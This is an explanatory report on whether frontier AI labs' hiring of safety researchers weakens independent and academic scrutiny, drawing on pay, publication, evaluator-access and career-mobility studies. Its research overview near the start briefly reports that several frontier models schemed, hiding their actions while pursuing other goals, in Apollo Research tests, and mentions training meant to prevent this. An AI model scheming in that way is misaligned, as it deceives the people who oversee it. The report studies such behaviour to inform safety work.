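# Frontier lab hiring and the supply of independent and academic AI safety research

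## What frontier labs, universities and independent groups do in AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of it is done at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These labs also hire many people who would otherwise study the models from a university, a nonprofit or a government body. Some researchers think this hiring removes the people best able to check the companies' claims, while others think it puts safety researchers where they can do their most useful work.

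### The research

The work falls roughly into alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance, though many projects belong under more than one of these.

Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend. One worry is scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing while pursuing a different goal. *Scheming research*, a catalogue of studies by the London group Apollo Research, includes a test of anti-scheming training. The training is based on deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written rules before it acts.

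Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, often before release. In December 2024 Apollo reported tests of six frontier models, several of which schemed when the testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Such a test shows that a model can scheme, but gives little idea of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside one of their models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers. Experiments like this require access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output. Without the weights, researchers can only send the model questions and read its replies.

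Governance researchers study which rules, institutions and company practices would limit the risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), for example, compares generative AI papers that companies and universities published between 2020 and March 2025. It sorts the safety papers into eight topics to show what each group studies.

### Who employs the researchers, and on what terms

Outside the frontier labs, safety researchers work in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent firms such as the interpretability company Goodfire. Some work alone. Outside research means safety research by anyone not employed by a frontier lab. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a lab that tests the lab's models or safeguards.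 It can be a charity, a business or a government body.

Investors and customers fund frontier labs, which spend much of the money on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Few safety projects need a whole training run, so that figure overstates university groups' disadvantage, but they still have one. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Federal agencies also have little interest in alignment research, Transformer reports, so most nonprofits turn to donors who worry about the risks of very powerful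 AI. The most prominent donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers, and is also Transformer's main funder. Taxpayers fund the public institutes. Independent firms depend on investors and clients, who can include the labs the firms examine.

Pay differs just as sharply. The median technical salary at OpenAI is roughly five times the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science. Labs also grant equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who leave early forfeit the unvested part. Equity also gives employees a personal stake in the company's valuation, which is why Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company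 they evaluate, as one of its conditions for independence.

Who controls publication also depends on the employer. At a lab, the company decides. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of refusal influenced which projects people took on. This is one person's account of one company, though Transformer reports that DeepMind also tightened its publication rules from about 2022. University researchers choose what to submit, but peer review delays publication by months. Nonprofits can publish what they like about models that anyone can use.

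Outside groups have less of that freedom once a lab shares confidential information with them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic has since relaxed its terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with less access, still needs approval to publish. The position of public institutes is mixed. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes among its outside testers and said that it reports testers' findings in its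 own model documentation "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings appear there, at least.

The remaining difference is access to models before release. Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier write in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. Access varies within the companies, however, and Transformer notes that some lab employees described having little more than academics do. University groups mostly work with public versions and with open models, whose weights anyone may download. In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier hold up as an example Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with open data and open weights. Researchers can examine every part of Apertus, but its builders never meant it to compete with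 frontier models, so it may lack the behaviour that most needs study.

Third-party evaluators sit somewhere in between. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has given outside groups early checkpoints, or saved versions of a model still in development, since the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outside groups often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo wants deeper access for itself, so it has an interest in the complaint, but both accounts could be true if practice varied between companies and models. Six METR employees now have office space, hardware and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams, though they don't work for the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November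 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

### The field in 2020

In 2020 only a handful of organisations worked on AI safety in this sense. OpenAI and DeepMind were the main labs with safety teams. The independent and academic groups were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded two decades earlier, Stuart Russell's CHAI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that before ChatGPT many corporate labs let established academics keep a university post at least part-time;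 some professors say this has become rarer, and others see no change. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Redwood Research, Apollo, METR and the public institutes also came after 2020. Much of the field already worked for OpenAI and DeepMind in 2020, and most of the groups that now test frontier models did not exist, so outside scrutiny has not declined from a high point that year.

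### The depletion claim and the reply to it

Scrutiny means testing, checking or criticising a lab's models, claims and conduct, with the freedom to publish the result. Depletion means a fall, caused by lab hiring, in the number of outside researchers, their share of the field, or their seniority and skill. The strongest argument that depletion is happening and damages scrutiny is that few people understand frontier models well enough to test them properly or notice when a company's safety report misleads, and labs can outbid every other employer for them. Labs can also offer models and compute that nobody else has, so they hire the most able researchers first. Once hired, researchers say less in public. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. On this view, universities also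 lose teachers as well as critics, so they train fewer new researchers.

On this view, the damage extends to people who never join a lab. *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, argues that many newcomers to AI safety hope to work at a lab one day and expect that a reputation for criticising labs would hurt their chances. This gives them an incentive to please a lab before it has offered them a job. If many outside researchers have this incentive, counting them will overstate how much scrutiny they provide.

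The researchers who remain outside the labs would then be more junior and more cautious, and the companies would become the main judges of their own products. A nonprofit policy manager quoted in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds it "very problematic" that people trust the labs' evidence because the labs have the best scientists, when the labs also have business reasons to make their models look robust. Chandar and Frazier warn that society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. Wiblin adds in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that events may move too fast for legislation, which would leave expert and public outrage as the quickest check available.

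These arguments rest on little data about safety research specifically. Sanders and Schneier say that the outflow of researchers from universities threatens independent critique and ethical scrutiny, but the studies they cite count AI and machine-learning researchers of every kind. Akash offers an impression of one community. Akcigit and colleagues study AI researchers in general, who may publish less without criticizing labs less.

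One argument for working at a frontier lab is that some safety research gains greatly from the lab's models and infrastructure. The forum essay *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists several such kinds of work. One is testing a model's capabilities and safeguards against specific threats. Another is building "model organisms", models that researchers train to show a dangerous trait so that they can try out remedies. A third is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors. Interpretability research also seems to need more and more compute. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, went to DeepMind because frontier safety research needed data, compute and a budget, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

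A safety method protects nobody until a developer builds it into a model, and a developer with no safety researchers would struggle to do that. Some of the labs' knowledge also reaches outsiders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* shows that company papers on safety and reliability received more citations in total than academic ones, even though the companies published fewer papers overall. Citations are a weak measure here, since a famous lab with a famous model will attract them anyway, but they do show that outsiders read and use the work. Some hires also leave the labs for independent groups. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was joining METR, where his experience of a lab should help him assess one.

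Both sides can be right, because the claim is about scrutiny and the reply is mostly about the quality of safety research. Suppose a professor who used to test commercial models joins a lab and develops a better way to detect deception. Safety research gains a method, but one fewer person outside the lab can check whether it works as well as the lab reports. The reply fully answers the claim only if someone else can do that checking, so the terms for partial insiders matter a great deal to this dispute. Six people at one company are a start, but the company agreed to their terms and could presumably decline to renew them.

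### Five narrower questions

There is some evidence on how many people moved, who they were, what they stopped doing, what they gained and who replaced them, but no single figure will settle the dispute.

Counts of people who move to frontier labs are easy to find but also easy to misread. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of an Atlantic article, reports more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies. The companies' recruits include physicists, mathematicians, economists and philosophers, so it is unclear from the total how many had ever worked on AI safety. A count of professors also misses people like Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at a major funder of outside work before leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). One departure like his may matter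 more than several by people new to the field.

The outside research lost when someone joins a frontier lab depends on what they worked on before. If they never examined a lab's models, their move does not reduce outside scrutiny of those models, however distinguished they are. What they gain also varies, since a job at a frontier lab does not guarantee a large share of its compute or access to its newest model.

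Replacement may be the hardest part to measure. The replacement rate is the share of people leaving outside research who are replaced by newcomers of similar ability, and similar ability is the difficult condition to meet. Beginners are plentiful. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, Transformer reports. Experienced researchers may be harder to replace. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who have gone to AI labs on academic leave to stay there, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. He was speaking of computer science in general, but if the same holds in AI safety, beginners will have too few people outside the labs to learn from.

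## When a lab's hire reduces outside scrutiny, and when it does not

When a frontier lab hires a safety researcher, outside research loses someone only if that person would otherwise have worked outside and nobody makes good the loss. A simple identity combines these conditions:

net loss = hires × share who would otherwise have worked outside × (1 − replacement rate)

Suppose labs hire 100 safety researchers in a year. Half would otherwise have worked outside the labs, and newcomers of similar ability replace 60% of them. The net loss to outside research is 100 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20 researchers. If newcomers replaced only 20%, the loss would double to 40.

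The replacement rate must exclude newcomers who would have worked in the field anyway, or the result will not measure the loss that hiring caused. A graduate who takes a departing researcher's post counts as a replacement if they would otherwise have left the field, but not if the same nonprofit would have hired them even without the vacancy.

Nobody has good figures for the last two terms in AI safety, and even the number of hires is uncertain.

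The share of a lab's hires who would otherwise have worked outside depends on how many outside jobs exist. The forum post *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that without new organisations, many of the people they could employ could not contribute at all, and some might join teams that make models more capable. A lab that hires one of these people for safety work takes little from outside research. This applies mostly to newcomers, because someone who already leads an outside team would probably have stayed in outside research.

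The replacement rate is harder to guess. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used to emphasise that if you turn down a job, someone else will usually do it, but in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) it apologised for sometimes oversimplifying the point. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much weaker. Filling one post can also open another, so if a nonprofit replaces its lost researcher with someone from a university group, outside research is still one person short.

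80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to estimate that one extra worker adds between zero and one jobs to an occupation. The extra worker pushes wages down slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave. If employers and workers respond equally strongly, the extra worker adds half a job. If regulators fix the number of places, as with medical training in Britain, the worker adds none. In very specialised work the figure is close to one, because employers will take anyone who meets their standard and few people do. The same reasoning applies in reverse when someone leaves.

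Some AI safety jobs are much easier to refill than others. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum review from spring 2026, so a fellow who drops out should be easy to replace. Some programmes still leave places empty, which suggests that they hold out for a certain standard. But when MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found a shortage of people who could supervise others. These were impressions from interviews, not measured vacancy rates, but they suggest a much lower replacement rate for senior researchers than for beginners.

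### Number, share and seniority

Every researcher counts equally in the net loss, so it can hide a change in who remains. Suppose a field starts with 400 outside researchers. Each year 100 people enter, labs hire 60 and another 20 leave for other work, so the outside group grows by 20 a year. Only 20 of the original 400 can lead an audit of a frontier model. If five people with that ability leave each year and two others gain it, the number who can lead an audit falls by three a year even though the outside group is growing.

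| Invented field | At the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 400 | 500 |
| Safety researchers at labs | 200 | 500 |
| Outside share of the field | 67% | 50% |
| Outside researchers able to lead an audit | 20 | 5 |

The outside group has grown by a quarter, but its share of the field has fallen and it has lost three-quarters of its audit leaders. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

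We also can't tell from the growth whether lab hiring helped or harmed the field. Suppose all 100 of each year's entrants would have come without the labs, and the 60 whom the labs hired would have stayed outside. There would now be 800 outside researchers, so lab hiring would have reduced the field by 300. But perhaps 60 of each year's entrants came only because they hoped for a lab job. Without labs, 40 people would have entered each year and 20 would have left, so the field would have reached 500 anyway and lab hiring would not have reduced it.

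### A model of universities and companies

Economists have also asked which research belongs in universities. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built a model around who controls research. Scientists in the model like to choose their own approach and will accept lower pay to do so. Companies pay more and tell scientists what to do.

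A line of research passes through several stages and yields a product worth *V* only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that does not advance the line. The scientist turns out to prefer the practical approach with probability *α*. A university pays scientists *R*, the amount they could earn in another profession, and lets them choose their approach, so each stage done there succeeds with probability *αp*.

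A company always orders the practical approach, which raises the probability to *p*. But its scientists will sometimes dislike this work and want *z* in compensation. They can't know in advance which approach they will prefer, so the company has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*.

At the final stage, the expected payoffs are:

company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

university: *αpV* − *R*

The company does better when *pV* is greater than *z*. At an earlier stage, the value of reaching the next stage replaces *V*, and it is smaller because the line of research can still fail. The company's advantage therefore shrinks as the work gets further from a product. In this model, it is never best to start research in a company and finish it in a university.

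Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that needs ten successful stages and would then be worth $10 billion. At the last stage, salaries hardly matter compared with having everyone work on the drug. At the first stage, the other nine might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding. Success at the first stage is therefore worth about $10 million, so it matters a great deal whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year.

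A company that takes over research too early will hire too few scientists. In one eight-stage example, the best plan keeps the first three stages in universities, and the research produces a product 7.8% of the time. If companies take over after the first stage, the figure falls to 4.4%. The example sets university wages at zero, which exaggerates the gap.

In another version, the alternative approach can open up a new line of research. Universities pursue some of these lines, but companies ignore them because the payoff is too distant to cover company wages, so company research should be narrower. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern in safety research, where corporate researchers concentrate on alignment and testing before release and give less attention to problems in deployed models, such as bias. A distant payoff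 doesn't explain this well, since a deployed model is already earning money. Companies may have less interest in publishing those problems.

The model also gives a reason to doubt a company's promise of research freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention that Google and 3M let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But the company keeps the right to intervene, and has more reason to do so as the work approaches a payoff. A researcher who joins a lab because it lets people publish may find that the terms change once a paper could affect a product. Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules since about 2022 would fit this pattern.

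### How well safety research fits

The model assumes an infinite supply of scientists, so a company can hire as many as it likes without leaving a university short. We can use it to help decide which employer suits a given kind of research, but not to predict what happens when twenty people know how to lead an audit and labs hire five of them.

It also assumes that a scientist is equally likely to succeed with the practical approach in either place. This is clearly wrong for some safety research, because a lab has models and compute that outsiders lack. Suppose the chance of success is *q* at a company and *p* at a university, with *q* the larger. The company does better whenever (*q* − *αp*) times the value of success exceeds (1 − *α*)*z*. The larger *q* is, the earlier the work should move to the company. If a project needs the weights of an unreleased model and outsiders can't get them,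 *p* is zero, and the university's lower wages can't make up for that.

Pay is another difficulty. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that pay differed by roughly 20–30% between jobs with more and less scientific freedom. Frontier labs can offer far larger premiums, enough to attract people who value their freedom highly. A high salary may also reflect how few people can do the work, in which case it is weak evidence of how much freedom the job takes away.

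Of the model's assumptions, the commercial payoff fits scrutiny worst. A method that makes an AI system more reliable could earn its developer money, so the model's conclusion that such work should move into a company at a late stage seems reasonable. An audit that shows a safety claim to be false may cost the developer money, however useful it is to everyone else. Bringing the audit closer to completion brings that company no closer to a payoff, so the argument for moving it there does not apply.

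### Why too little scrutiny gets done

Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would spare each of a million users $5 of harm. The public would gain $5 million, but no single user has a reason to pay more than $5, and all of them benefit from the published result whether they pay or not. Economists call this a public good, which markets tend to undersupply.

Aghion and colleagues credit Nelson (1959) and Arrow (1962) with the argument that companies invest too little in basic research because they can't capture its full value. They leave this problem out of their own model to show that universities would be useful even without it, but it matters more for scrutiny than anything in the model.

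The critic also faces personal risks that the public does not. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) opens with the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. It says Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks and limitations of large language models. By February, nearly 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her. Gebru lost her job over research that might have benefited anyone affected by those models. An outside critic has no job at Google to lose, but one who hopes to work there could hurt their chances of being hired.

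A software company that loses a good engineer can use the revenue the engineer brought in to pay for a successor, but when a nonprofit loses an auditor, no customer loses revenue, so a donor or a government has to notice the gap and pay to fill it. A lab may pay for outside tests, but it has little reason to buy the ones most likely to embarrass it.

### Checks inside and outside a lab

A hire that weakens outside checks on a lab may strengthen its internal ones. The overall effect depends on whether more of one kind of check makes the other less useful (substitutes) or more useful (complements).

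A lab's own testers and outside testers are at least partly substitutes in finding flaws. Suppose the lab's team finds 80% of serious flaws and an outside group finds 50%, with neither more likely to catch a flaw because the other does. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The lab then hires the outside group's best tester. Its own team now finds 85% and the outside group 30%, so together they miss 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5%. The lab's testing has improved, but the two groups together miss slightly more serious flaws than before.

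If the outside group had found only flaws that the lab also found, the same hire would have cut the share of flaws missed from 20% to 15%. The overlap between the two groups' findings therefore matters as much as how good each group is.

Lab safety staff and outside researchers are more like complements when it comes to fixing flaws. MATS Research describes staff at frontier companies who turn safety ideas into production systems, for example by reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. It says nobody can study this work outside the labs. An outside group's discovery is worth more if the company employs people who can act on it. The company's safety staff may also find it easier to get a flaw fixed when their managers know that outsiders could find it too.

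Neither calculation covers what the public learns, since a lab could find every flaw in its model and disclose only half of them. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers in general publish less after moving to industry, so a lab may gain knowledge that outsiders never see. A hire harms scrutiny least when the person was looking for flaws the lab wants to find and fix, such as faults that drive customers away, and most when the person was checking something the lab would prefer to keep quiet.

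### Whether lab jobs draw new people in

Some people may train in AI safety because they hope to work at a lab, but end up working outside one. Migration economists have found this effect in other occupations. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happened after the United States offered more visas to foreign nurses. Between 2000 and 2006, about 27,000 Filipino nurses left for the US, while about 114,000 newly qualified nurses obtained licences in the Philippines.

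Many of the new nurses might have qualified anyway, so a study in the review used the sudden change in visa numbers to isolate the effect. It estimated that nine new nurses obtained licences for each additional one who left. In the identity above, that is a replacement rate of nine, or a net gain of eight nurses per departure.

The effect is smaller in other cases. Yang, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *International Migration*, report 1.1 new skilled workers in Fiji for each one who emigrated. They suggest that a large gain requires training institutions that can expand and enough uncertainty about leaving that many trainees stay. Batista and colleagues add that the skills must also be useful at home.

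AI safety probably meets the condition about uncertainty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and labs are unlikely to hire them all. Many of the skills are also useful outside labs, since evaluators and academics need people who can run experiments quickly. Less is known about where fellows go. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but that figure combines jobs inside and outside labs, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that less prestigious programmes probably do worse.

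Training in AI safety is more vulnerable to departures than nursing training was in the Philippines. Philippine colleges could open new nursing programmes, and a nurse's emigration usually didn't reduce a college's capacity to teach. In AI safety, a lab may hire the teacher. MATS Research heard that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so losing one mentor can leave several beginners without a place.

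A study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin gives some idea of the harm done when a professor leaves. It covered AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and the companies that students from those universities went on to found. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the sample as 3,000 science and engineering alumni, 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 AI startups. After professors left, students founded fewer and weaker AI startups, which raised less early funding. The effect was largest for PhD students, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Founding a startup is very different from auditing AI safety, but both depend on specialised knowledge that students get from a small number of people.

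Some of the people who leave will come back. Batista and colleagues cite a study in which African scientists who returned after training in the US raised their colleagues' publication output by 12%. Former lab employees could do something similar for outside groups, as Joe Benton may do at METR. Batista and colleagues also note that emigration can remove people who would have held leaders to account, though in several of the studies they cite, emigrants and returnees strengthened the demand for better government.

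Even temporary losses can take time to reverse. When eastern Europeans gained the right to work elsewhere in the European Union, labour costs in their home countries rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, and both effects faded as companies adjusted. Outside safety groups may adjust too, but a beginner who enters the field because of lab demand will need years before they can lead an audit, and labs will release many models in the meantime.

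## Career and payroll records of AI researchers who left universities

The best records of people leaving universities cover AI researchers of every kind, without separating out safety research. They end between 2019 and 2023, so most of what they cover happened before ChatGPT, when OpenAI was still small and Anthropic was new or did not exist. We can still learn a good deal from them about whom companies hire, how much they pay and what happens to a researcher's published work after a move.

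### Counting the people who left

Akcigit and colleagues linked a large database of academic papers to the earnings records that US employers file for unemployment insurance. This gave them the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was one of seven, which include machine learning and computer vision but also data science and mathematical optimisation. Payroll records have a big advantage over publication records because they still cover people who stop publishing after leaving a university.

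To link the two, they looked for people with an author's name who lived within 50 miles of the author's institution, then checked whether any had worked there within two years of the paper. They found the right person for 63% of author-paper pairs. The method fails for people who live far from the institution they list and works poorly for the 16% of authors whose first or last name appears in the database as a single letter. It also misses some doctoral students because their stipends do not always count as wages.

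"Industry" in these records means any employer outside higher education. This includes healthcare employers, where researchers over 45 often went after leaving universities. A researcher who leaves Berkeley for a nonprofit such as METR also counts as having moved to industry, even though the total number of independent and academic researchers is unchanged.

In 2001, 48% of the AI researchers worked in industry, and by 2019 the figure was 68%. But the number in universities roughly tripled over two decades, as the counts for successive five-year periods show. (People who changed sector within a period appear in both columns.)

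| Around | In industry | In universities | University share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 52% |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 47% |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 41% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 35% |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 35% |

These figures fit depletion in the sense of a falling share of researchers at universities, but not a falling number, although universities might have grown faster if companies had hired fewer people. Changes in the seniority of university researchers are harder to judge. Akcigit and colleagues think that doctoral students and adjunct teachers make up a growing part of the university group, which would make it more junior, but its median age stayed at 42 while the median age in industry fell from 39 to 37.

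Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. By the end of the period, universities had roughly a third of the researchers but still published about two-thirds of the papers.

### Pay

The pay gap between industry and universities widened most at the top. An industry researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. A university researcher at the same percentile earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021. The gap grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million a year, an increase of roughly 400%. Among scientists in general, the gap at the top grew by 75%.

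At the 90th percentile, industry pay more than doubled, from $236,300 to $517,300, while university pay rose by about 1%. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% in real terms, but this partly reflects the growing number of students in the group, so a professor who stayed in the same job did not necessarily take a pay cut.

These figures probably understate what companies pay, especially frontier labs, which pay partly in equity. The records include stock options only once an employee exercises them, and they leave out any later rise in the value of the shares. Some offers since 2021 have also been far larger. Schneier on Security mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years, or more than $60 million a year, to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up. However, a single offer to a founder doesn't show what safety researchers earn.

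Most researchers who leave universities gain much less than the top figures suggest. Three years after a move to industry, AI researchers earned 63% more, relative to their earlier pay, than researchers who had moved to another university. The equivalent gain for scientists in general was 23%.

The share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s, as top salaries climbed. Companies were also buying far more computing power in those years, and it is hard to tell from payroll records how many researchers left for the pay and how many for the computing power. A university that raised its salaries would still lose researchers who wanted more computing power.

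Some academics take company money without leaving their universities. The share of university AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Income from these jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of the group's earnings, while both figures barely changed among scientists in general. The true figures are higher, because consulting fees usually don't appear in payroll records. These researchers still count as academics, but a professor with a second job at a lab may feel less free to criticise it.

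### Who leaves

Young AI researchers leave universities for industry far more often than older ones. In 2021, 6.6% of those under 40 moved, compared with 1.1% of those aged 40 or over. The rate for the younger group was 4.4% in 2010. About 70% of the people who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

After 2017 the extra departures went to large, established companies. The share of young researchers moving each year to firms more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.0% early in the records to 2.6% by about 2017. It then rose to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Google, founded in 1998, passed the 20-year mark in 2018, so some of the rise may come from Google being reclassified as established. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to count as established, and we can learn little about either from these figures.

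Jurowetzki and colleagues studied what kind of researcher leaves universities. They had no payroll data, so they tracked people through the employers listed on their papers between 2000 and 2020. Of the 60,701 researchers they could follow for at least five years, 8% moved from a university to industry. This must be an undercount, since it misses anyone who stopped publishing when they joined a company.

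They then estimated how the chance of leaving in a given year varied with a researcher's record. Researchers who published on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, were about 1.8 times as likely to leave as others of the same sex, seniority and field. The ratio fell to about 1.2 after they adjusted for citations and other measures. Citations mattered more, as doubling a researcher's total raised the estimated yearly chance of leaving by roughly 30%. Publishing more papers lowered it slightly. Companies seem to prefer researchers with a few influential papers to those with many ordinary ones.

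They also hire heavily from elite universities. Of the AI researchers who left the five institutions ranked highest for research, a quarter went into industry and most of the rest went to other universities or public bodies.

Jurowetzki, Hain and two co-authors returned to the subject in 2025, in *Private Sector Is Hoarding AI Researchers*. They reported that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Schneier on Security repeats this claim.

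The figure comes from a statistical model based on nearly seven million papers, and it compares two groups that differ in both experience and citations. In the payroll records, researchers under 40 leave about six times as often as older ones (6.6% against 1.1%), so differences in citations would have to explain most of the remaining gap. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people leave. If one in a thousand average veterans moved each year, only one in ten of the young stars would.

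If labs choose safety researchers in the same way, they will first hire the people whose work outside the labs has attracted the most attention. A count of departures would then understate the loss to academic and independent research.

### Accepted and rejected authors at one conference

Companies may seek out people with strong research records, or people who already want company jobs may write more AI papers. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. They matched authors at 89 computer science conferences to profiles on an online professional network, which gave them career histories up to 2023 for about 150,000 of the nearly 900,000 people who had published there. Their "top firms" are Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The list does not include OpenAI,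 Anthropic or xAI.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 and had not worked at a top firm in the year before the conference. ICLR accepted the papers of 5,826 of them and rejected those of 11,963.

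Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the accepted papers were better. Their most common referee score averaged 6.3 out of 10, against 4.0 for the rejected papers. But for papers with scores near 6, acceptance depended partly on luck. When another leading conference, NeurIPS, tested its own process in 2014, a second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Among authors whose papers scored near 6, what happened to the rejected ones therefore gives some idea of what would have happened to the accepted ones without a publication.

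Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, earlier jobs and publications, and gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rejected author with a 75% chance of acceptance therefore had a weight of 3, and one with a 20% chance had a weight of 0.25. After weighting, the two groups matched on almost every measure, but the accepted papers still had a mean score 0.4 points higher.

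The last step was to compare how each group's employment changed after the conference. An accepted paper raised the chance of working at a top firm by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. For people who already held other university jobs, it was about 2 points.

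Among students and postdocs, acceptance had a lasting effect on men's chances of joining a top firm but not on women's. Acceptance made women about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track post (a university job that can become permanent) in the first two years after the conference.

The method assumes that the two weighted groups would have had similar careers if ICLR had treated them alike. The remaining difference in their scores casts a little doubt on this assumption. But many authors take a rejected paper to another conference, so the true value of publishing may be larger than the estimate. Either way, the effect is modest, and most accepted authors did not join a top firm because of one paper.

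The comparison covers hiring but not what people publish afterwards. It suggests that companies respond to public evidence of ability, so a university group may lose people soon after they show what they can do.

### What people publish after they leave

Akcigit and colleagues measured the change in published work by comparing researchers who left for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. They chose a comparison group that had also moved because people who change jobs may differ from people who don't. They studied moves between 2004 and 2018, and kept only researchers who had spent four years in universities before the move and four years in industry after it. They excluded the year before each move because looking for a job might disrupt someone's work.

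Output fell relative to the comparison group by about 25% in the year of the move, 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 65% after three. The gradual fall suggests that people were still publishing work they had begun at a university, so a new hire's early output is a poor predictor of how much they will publish later.

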